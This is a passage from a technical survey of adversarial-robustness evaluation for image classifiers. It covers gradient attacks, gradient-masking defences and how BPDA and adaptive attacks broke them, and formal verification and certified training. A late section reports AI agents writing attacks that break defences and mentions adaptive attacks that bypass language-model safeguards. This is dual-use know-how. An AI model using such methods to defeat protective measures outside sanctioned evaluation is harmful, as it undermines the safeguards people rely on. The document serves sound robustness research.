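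Many real cases are much easier to solve than the hardest possible case. A solver can discard whole groups of combinations of unit states when a bound shows that none of them makes the margin negative. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 4,804 ReLU units, but on average only 121 were undecided at ε = 0.1. For more than 95% of the images, the solver did not have to try any unit's two states separately.

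That network had been trained to make proofs easy. An adversarially trained network with the same layout had 546 undecided units on average, and the solver took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. Exact answers are therefore harder to get for adversarially trained networks.

### Counting the misses

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with the exact answer on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table covers four networks with the same layout, each trained for its own ε using the proof-friendly method. The last column gives the share of breakable images that PGD failed to break, leaving out images that the network already got wrong without an attack.

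| ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | True error under attack | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed only 27 images in the test set, and its estimate of robust accuracy was almost right. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976. A limit of 0.4 is extreme, since changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

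Much of the gap at 0.4 probably comes from a weak run of PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested a similar network at the same limit. PGD with five random starts gave a robust accuracy of 54.96%, while the exact value was 52.40%. That gap is 2.6 points, compared with 9.8 in the table.

The table also can't separate the effect of a larger ε from differences between the four networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) provides a better comparison, because it tests one MNIST network at several values of ε. A strong version of PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found errors on 3.90% of images at ε = 0.2, 6.12% at 0.3 and 10.34% at 0.4. A solver showed that the true error was at most 4.48%, 8.05% and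 14.88%, respectively. The largest possible gap thus grows from 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the solver, because images it could not settle in time count as errors.

Networks trained on PGD's own perturbations matter most here, but there is less evidence about them. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case error of one with just 400 ReLU units. PGD found errors on 9.03% of images, while the true figure was 9.74%. It therefore missed 12% of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack but could be made to misclassify.

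For the larger adversarially trained network, with 4,804 units, PGD found errors on 4.10% of images. The solver raised this to 4.21% but reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on another 3%, so the true error could be as high as 7.21%. PGD may therefore have missed between about 3% and 43% of the images on which an error is possible.

On colour photographs, the solver came close to an exact answer for a proof-friendly CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units. At a perturbation size of 8/255, PGD found an error rate of 76.52%, while the true worst-case rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The network misclassified 72.93% of images without an attack, so this gap of about one percentage point means that PGD missed roughly a fifth of the correct predictions that an attack could break.

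### Where and why the search fails

PGD tends to miss harmful perturbations that are close in size to the limit, ε. Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by the size of the smallest change that would fool the network, and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the required change approached ε. This makes sense because a harmful region that barely extends into the allowed set usually takes up little of it, and few random starts lead there.

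Gowal and colleagues examined one such failure, on a handwritten 8 from the MNIST test set. With ε = 0.1, PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten starting points and never changed the prediction. The exact solver found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify the digit as a 2.

They plotted the loss around the image and found two reasons the search had missed the harmful perturbation. First, the perturbation was in a corner of the allowed set, and fixed-size steps kept carrying the search from one edge to another without landing in the corner. Second, over a large part of the set, the gradient pointed away from that corner, as it does above 0 in the two-unit network. Smaller steps towards the end of the search could fix the first problem but not the second.

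Lee and Chandrakasan found three further causes in networks that nobody had designed to resist attacks:

- **The loss is almost zero.** The gradient then almost vanishes, but aiming at the second most likely class avoids the problem. On one CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, this cut accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.
- **Units switch on or off during a step.** The gradient is computed with every unit in its current state. In one network, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units, so the gradient no longer described the network that the altered image met.
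- **The search stops too early.** One network kept 7.11% accuracy under five steps of PGD, while a comparison network kept 0.12%. After 100 steps the first network's accuracy was also below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage had come from the short search.

Adversarial training seems to remove most of these problems. Correcting for the first two lowered the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 65.58% to 64.82%. But on the MNIST network with an exact robust accuracy of 52.40%, the corrections lowered PGD's estimate from 54.96% to 54.09%, only about a third of the way to the exact value. Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that there may be other causes of the remaining misses, or better corrections for the known ones.

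### When 10,000 restarts are not enough

The largest known failures of the search happen when a network faces a different kind of perturbation from the one it was trained on. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used an ℓ2 limit to attack the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained under an ℓ∞ limit. Square Attack also did much better than PGD in this setting.

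Like the exact solver, their search uses the fact that the network is linear within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off. A standard optimisation method can find the shortest harmful perturbation within such a region. The search does this in one region, picks a random point near the best perturbation so far, and repeats the optimisation in that point's region. It takes up to 500 of these steps from each of five starting perturbations. Because it samples regions instead of covering them all, as an exact method would have to, it also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

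The table shows the percentage of the first 500 test images that two networks still classified correctly with an ℓ2 limit of 2.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 10.6 | 81.2 |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 2.8 | 53.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | 0.6 | 64.4 |
| Search through linear regions | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Almost every image had a harmful ℓ2 perturbation within the limit, but PGD missed about half of these perturbations even with 400,000 gradient steps per image. Someone who relied on PGD would have wrongly concluded that ℓ∞ training also gave good protection against ℓ2 perturbations. PGD may have missed so many perturbations partly because of the thresholds in this network's first layer. The gradient for a pixel below its threshold is zero until the search moves the pixel past the threshold.

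The problem also occurred on CIFAR-10 networks, where PGD with 10,000 restarts sometimes left robust accuracy 20 points higher than the best attack did. The Carlini–Wagner attack always came within 2 points of the best attack on those networks, but it did badly on the MNIST network. Using several different kinds of search therefore protects against such errors better than running one of them for longer.

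### Measuring the same network again

We can see the effect of stronger searches on the two best-known networks of Mądry and colleagues, tested under the limits they were trained for. The AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein.

| Attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| **MNIST, ε = 0.3** | |
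| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% |

On MNIST, 20 restarts succeeded on nearly 3% more of the images than a single run of the same length. The starting point therefore sometimes determines whether the attack succeeds, even though the final losses around an image are similar.

The early figures were several points too high, but later attacks have not overturned them. Each new attack also lowers the estimates by less, which is encouraging. But the estimates can level off because the attacks all miss the same perturbations, as repeated restarts would in the twelve-input example.

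For large modern networks, the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Recent evaluations mostly compare one attack with another. In 2025, for instance, Doldo and colleagues found that extra random starts lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but this comparison can't reveal perturbations that PGD rarely reaches from any start.

The exact comparisons come from networks that are small or that were trained to make proofs easy, so their miss rates may not hold for other networks. Adversarial training might make PGD more reliable by smoothing the loss, or less reliable by removing mainly the harmful perturbations that PGD can find. When Gowal and colleagues tried to verify their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, PGD found errors on 75.95% of images, and the solver could not prove that the true error rate was below 100%.

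## Defences that blocked the search without removing the perturbations

Gradient search misses some harmful perturbations on most networks, but against certain published defences it missed nearly all of them. These defences caused gradient masking, where a network's gradients become useless to an attack although harmful perturbations still exist. Testing such a network with PGD alone gives a high robust accuracy that a better search can sharply reduce.

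*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

### Three kinds of masking and how to undo them

A defence shatters the gradient when it includes an operation whose derivative is zero, undefined or numerically unreliable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 before passing the image to the network. Lowering a pixel from 0.51 to 0.49, which a limit of 8/255 allows, changes the rounded value from 2/3 to 1/3. But the rounded value is constant on either side of this jump, so its derivative is zero and PGD never moves. An attacker can still make the harmful change, and the rounding makes it about 17 times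 larger.

Athalye and colleagues' repair is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It keeps the rounding when computing the scores, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. A rounded image looks much like the original, so the simplest replacement is to pretend that rounding changes nothing. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ is the loss of the network behind it, the attacker uses

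$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\quad\text{at } z=g(x).$$

An attacker who removes the rounding only when computing gradients gets slightly wrong gradients, so the attack may need more steps. If the attacker also removes the rounding from the forward computation, the attack is far less effective, because it searches a different network from the one that will classify the image.

Randomised defences produce a different gradient each time they run. One ImageNet defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 outcomes. A perturbation that works for one outcome may fail for the next. The attacker can instead raise the average loss over the random choices $t$, a method called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so $k$ random choices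 give an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Other defences pass the image through a long loop of computation before classifying it, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. A gradient that halves or doubles in each of 100 rounds shrinks or grows by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The attacker can avoid this problem by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over $z$ without differentiating the loop.

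Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs and found adversarial examples for MNIST digits, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered some of these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

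### What the repaired attacks found

The table compares each defence's accuracy in its original evaluation with its accuracy under the new attacks, where Athalye and colleagues give both. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with digits that show which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend replaces each image with a nearby one that is more probable under a generative model.

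| Defence | Kind of masking | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (strongest version) | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Some of the original tests had obvious gaps. The original test of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network, used only a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

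Masking also made adversarial training less effective. Adversarially trained networks kept 30% accuracy under attack with thermometer encoding and about 50% without it. The attack used in training was too weak to find the perturbations that mattered, so the network never learned to resist them.

The two methods that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other method kept 15% at half the usual perturbation limit, close to the 16% reported in its original paper.

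### Signs that an attack is stuck

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack can correct its course as it goes, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker. On the adversarially trained thermometer network, perturbations from another network left 67% accuracy, while the inventors' white-box attack left 80%.
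- Accuracy stays above zero when perturbations are unlimited. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. Harmful directions are usually rare, so 100,000 random guesses should not beat a working gradient.
- A much larger ε barely increases the attack's success. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed under the larger one, and many new ones become available.

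Researchers can misread these signs. One defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes, and its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Perturbations that large can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The inventors' attack must therefore have missed harmful perturbations for at least about 30% of the images, yet they took the fall in accuracy as ε increased as evidence against masking.

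A bug in the attack software can also make a network look robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks that scores each by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

### Rules for testing a defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after every detail of that defence is fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how to test a defence with such attacks.

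The inventors of a defence should state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Without one, no experiment could refute their claim of robustness. Anyone who tries to break the defence must respect the same limits. An ℓ∞ perturbation that exceeds the stated ℓ2 limit may reveal a useful fact about the network, but it does not refute a claim about ℓ2 robustness.

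The test should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may keep a small secret if its owner can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output.

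The inventors of a defence must then try as hard as they can to break it. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings on older defences. Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack breaks 30 of 100 images and a second breaks a different 30, robust accuracy is at most 40%, although either attack alone would give a figure of 70%.

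Several weak defences used together still need to be tested against an attack that takes the whole combination into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that, under such attacks, combinations were not significantly harder to break than their individual parts.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Almost no new defences had adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences. They did this by making better use of existing techniques.

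k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) was built to mask gradients. It keeps the largest activations in each layer, 10% of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the scores jump. The inventors ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. For a black-box test they used perturbations from a separately trained network, which often transfer poorly, and they did not try attacks that query the defended network directly.

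Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by taking 100 steps, each time estimating the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random perturbations. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The defence therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

Several other defences appeared robust because their tests used an unsuitable loss. The defence based on error-correcting codes took logarithms that made its gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and switched to the margin loss, which reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts reduced it to below 5%.

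Another defence scored each class by comparing the image's features with a fixed centre for that class. The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the cross-entropy loss gave attackers little gradient to follow. An attack that instead moved the features towards the centre of a wrong class reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

Some tests attacked only part of the defence. One defence compressed each image before classifying it, to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Its inventors made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then showed that compression neutralised them. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression step and the classifier together, they could fool the defence by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

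Two cases show why it helps to study how a defence behaves before attacking it:

- One defence added random noise to an image and rejected it if the scores changed too much. Standard attacks produced examples that were either unusually confident or unusually close to the boundary, and the detector could catch both. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores match those of a genuine image from another class, averaged over the noise. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the examples.
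- A randomised classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who submitted the same image 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one wrong answer without changing a pixel.

All but one of the groups behind the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the underlying ideas might still improve robustness. The problem has also recurred outside image classification. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass defences for language models.

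### What a standard attack catches and what it misses

The table shows a selection from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
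| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of four of these defences to almost zero without being adapted to them. Accuracy that low shows that a defence doesn't work, but not whether its first tests missed the weakness because gradients were masked or because the attacks were too weak.

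AutoAttack itself gives misleading results for some defences. The k-WTA network in the table is the one with jumping scores that Croce and Hein tested, not one of the two that Tramèr and colleagues broke. One run of Auto-PGD together with 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 7.40%. The lower figure for Stable Neural ODE comes from adding perturbations computed on the network that the defence was built from. This transfer attack found adversarial examples that the white-box attacks had missed, which is a warning sign of masking.

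The error for MeanSparse is smaller but changes the ranking. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their averages. Under AutoAttack, the modified network had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, the highest on the leaderboard, while the original had 73.71%. When the attackers used BPDA to get past the new operation, the modified network's accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original's. A second network showed the same pattern, with 71.07% before the modification, 72.08% after it and 68.94% once the attack was adapted.

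### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence had needed its own analysis. AI agents may change this, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 image defences, of which 24 were clean versions written as exercises for a self-study course and 51 used real research code. The agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to return perturbed images within the usual limits. It succeeded if it reduced the network's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the clean images. The agent worked in four stages: running the defended network, making it differentiable, trying one gradient step and extending this to PGD.

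In March 2025, the best agent on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of the 24 (75%). It broke 9 of the 51 defences in research code (17%), although the paper's abstract gives 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the defences in research code, but only 13 of the exercises.

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real code came before it had a working attack. It got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and PGD worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. When PGD failed because the gradients were masked, the agent never found the right fix.

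Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the July version of their paper. A combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These are the newest published figures, but models have become much better at programming since then, so agents could probably break more than 37% of the real defences now.

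The highest possible score may be well below 100%, because some defences work. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under the best known attack. An agent that matched this attack would still fail under the benchmark's rule. *Claudini* (2026), which used agents to develop attacks on language models, argues that any new defence should at least withstand attack by such agents.

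### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

Some papers have treated the attacker's limited computing power and knowledge as protection. The paper on random resizing called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". The paper on image transformations described attackers' lack of access to the random choices as particularly important. A real attacker may have little time, no access to the weights and a limited number of queries, so a defence that fails the strict test could still prevent many attacks.

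Carlini and colleagues had accepted part of this argument in 2019, when they wrote that a spam filter whose model attackers can't reach needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. A defence that fails when the attacker knows the weights might still help when the weights are secret, so *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers.

Athalye and colleagues reply that a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds equally often on both. Their attack on random resizing also shows how unreliable estimates of the required computation can be. By averaging over samples of the random patterns, they made the supposedly impossible attack practical and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

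The k-WTA results also show that the number of queries used by one successful attack is only an upper limit on the number needed. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues tried 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, so it needed about two million evaluations of the network per image, far too many for an attacker with a small query budget. But Square Attack, with at most 5,000 queries per image, had already reduced the accuracy of another k-WTA network to 20.44%.

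A claim that a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find therefore needs its own threat model and adaptive tests. For example, it could state the network's accuracy against any attacker limited to 1,000 queries. Even a defence that passed these tests would be of little use to someone who wants to know the network's worst-case behaviour, because the harmful inputs would still exist.

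## Proving that no harmful perturbation exists

To prove that a prediction is safe, a verifier needs a lower bound on the margin over the perturbation set. If that bound is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The mixed-integer solver that Tjeng and colleagues used computes the minimum margin exactly, but it is too slow for most large networks. Other verifiers start with a lower bound that is quick to compute and refine it only when it is too low to prove the prediction safe.

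### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method passes a range of values through the network in place of a single image. Each pixel value starts with a range from ε below its original to ε above. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of its range with zero. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each score, at about the cost of two ordinary passes through the network.

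The two-unit network that fooled gradient search has the margin $1-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta-0.5)$. The table shows the interval calculation for two limits on δ.

| | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first unit | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Output of the second unit | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Lower bound on the margin | 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.3 |
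| True minimum | 0.7 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.6 the bound is positive and certifies the prediction. At ε = 0.8 it is negative, although no allowed change is harmful. This negative bound combines an output of 0.8 from the first unit, which requires δ = 0.8, with an output of 0.3 from the second, which requires δ = −0.8. These outputs cannot occur together because both units depend on the same δ, but the intervals are computed separately for each unit. For this network, they certify the prediction up to ε ≈ 0.71, while it is safe up to about 0.83. In a deep network, the error grows from layer to layer.

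### Replacing each ReLU with a line

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output never rises above the line joining the two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

At ε = 0.8, the line for the first unit is $0.5\delta+0.4$ and the line for the second is $0.15-0.1875\delta$. Both units lower the margin, so putting these lines in their place gives a lower bound:

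$$1-0.5\,(0.5\delta+0.4)-3\,(0.15-0.1875\delta)=0.35+0.3125\,\delta.$$

The linear bound's lowest value on the allowed range is 0.1, at δ = −0.8. This is positive, so the linear bound certifies the prediction where the interval bound failed. It equals the true minimum here because the margin is lowest at an end of the range, where the lines touch the ReLUs. The bound is much looser in the middle of the range. At δ = 0 it is 0.35, while the true margin is 1. This error can matter in larger networks, where the margin may be lowest at a point where the lines are not exact.

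When a unit raises the margin, the verifier must instead use a line below the ReLU. Any line $\alpha z$ with α between 0 and 1 works, so the verifier can choose the α that gives the highest lower bound on the margin.

### Branch-and-bound

If the first bound is too low, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, and stop if it is positive.
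2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU unit that could be on or off, and create one case for each.
3. Bound the margin in each case, and discard every case with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining cases again. Stop when none are left, when a harmful perturbation turns up, or when time runs out.

Interval bounds can certify the two-unit network at ε = 0.8 after a single split, which removes the impossible combination that made the original bound too loose. If the first unit is on, δ is between 0 and 0.8, so the second unit is off and the margin is at least 0.6. If the first unit is off, δ is between −0.8 and 0, and the margin is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

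The number of cases can double with each round of splits, so a good verifier has to bound each case quickly. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, according to the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β handles the splits. In a case where a unit is on, its input $z$ is at least zero, so subtracting $\beta z$ from the margin, with β ≥ 0, can't raise it. The minimum of

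$$\text{margin}-\beta z$$

over the whole perturbation set is therefore a valid lower bound for that case. The program raises the bound by gradient ascent on α and β. Every permitted choice of these numbers gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time without making the proof wrong.

### How much verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier solves an instance by proving the property or producing a counterexample. Many instances concern image classifiers, and the rest cover uses such as aircraft collision warnings and power grids.

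The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to 20 minutes for a large ImageNet network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, ran PGD and then computed linear bounds without branching. It solved 1,551 instances, but only 544 of these were proofs.

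*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular instances, or 95.4%, in the previous year's contest. Its share was lower in 2026 because of harder benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks in the regular track both years, its share rose to 96.5%, while on the other eight it was 82.7%. The table shows some of its results. The instances were not all the same in the two years, so small differences mean little.

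| Benchmark | Time limit in 2026 | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Fully connected networks on small images | 30 seconds | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |
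| Networks trained to make proofs easier | 6 minutes | Not included | 63.3% |

The benchmarks' proposers often chose instances for their difficulty, so these percentages are not robust accuracies. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out images that simple linear bounds can certify.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, though in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 weights, but α,β-CROWN solved 123 of their 200 instances, even though ε was only 1/255.

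SoundnessBench, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, includes counterexamples hidden where PGD rarely reaches. SuperSimple found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Vibecheck, from a different team, found 39, so the result does not depend on the designers' own tool.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Verifiers do badly on networks trained only against PGD. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes a lower bound on the margin for each wrong class, usually with interval arithmetic, and puts these bounds into the cross-entropy loss.

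For the two-unit network with two classes, the loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. With ε = 0.8, a PGD run that starts above zero ends at a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. The true worst-case loss is 0.64, and the interval bound gives 0.85. Adversarial training would lower the loss that PGD finds, but the true worst-case loss may stay high. Certified training lowers the interval bound, which the true worst-case loss can never exceed.

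Training on loose interval bounds has usually produced better networks than training on tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes earlier work that similarly concluded that tighter relaxations add jumps to the training loss and make it harder to minimise. Interval training also changes the network so that the intervals fit it better, so a bound that is loose at the start of training may become tighter.

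Training on interval bounds can still restrict a network more than robustness requires. In the two-unit network, training can improve the interval bound by shrinking the first unit's weight of 0.5, although that unit is off at the true worst input, δ = −0.8. Such constraints help explain why certified training lowers clean accuracy so much.

Newer methods therefore mix interval bounds with PGD. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the two losses:

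$$\lambda\,L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PGD}}.$$

In the two-unit example, equal weights give 0.65, which is very close to the true worst case of 0.64 only by coincidence. The average can be above or below the true value, so it isn't a proof by itself, and a verifier has to certify the network after training. Another hybrid, SABR, uses PGD to pick a small box inside the perturbation set and computes interval bounds only for that box.

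In their method, AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD term with one based on a teacher network that they had already trained adversarially. The new term trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on perturbed images as the teacher gives on the originals, and the method adds the interval loss to it. The table compares the teacher and student, which have the same seven-layer design, on CIFAR-10.

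| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are estimates from ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN certified within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be more robust than the student at 8/255, but almost nothing has been proved about its robustness there. The student's robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. An older CIFAR-10 network listed on RobustBench, with 44.73% clean accuracy, has an even smaller gap at 8/255 between its accuracy under AutoAttack (32.64%) and its proven accuracy (32.24%).

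Requiring a proof still sacrifices a lot of accuracy, since the best uncertified networks keep more than 70% accuracy under attack at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results that Melis and colleagues collected also show much slower progress at this limit than at 2/255.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
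| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

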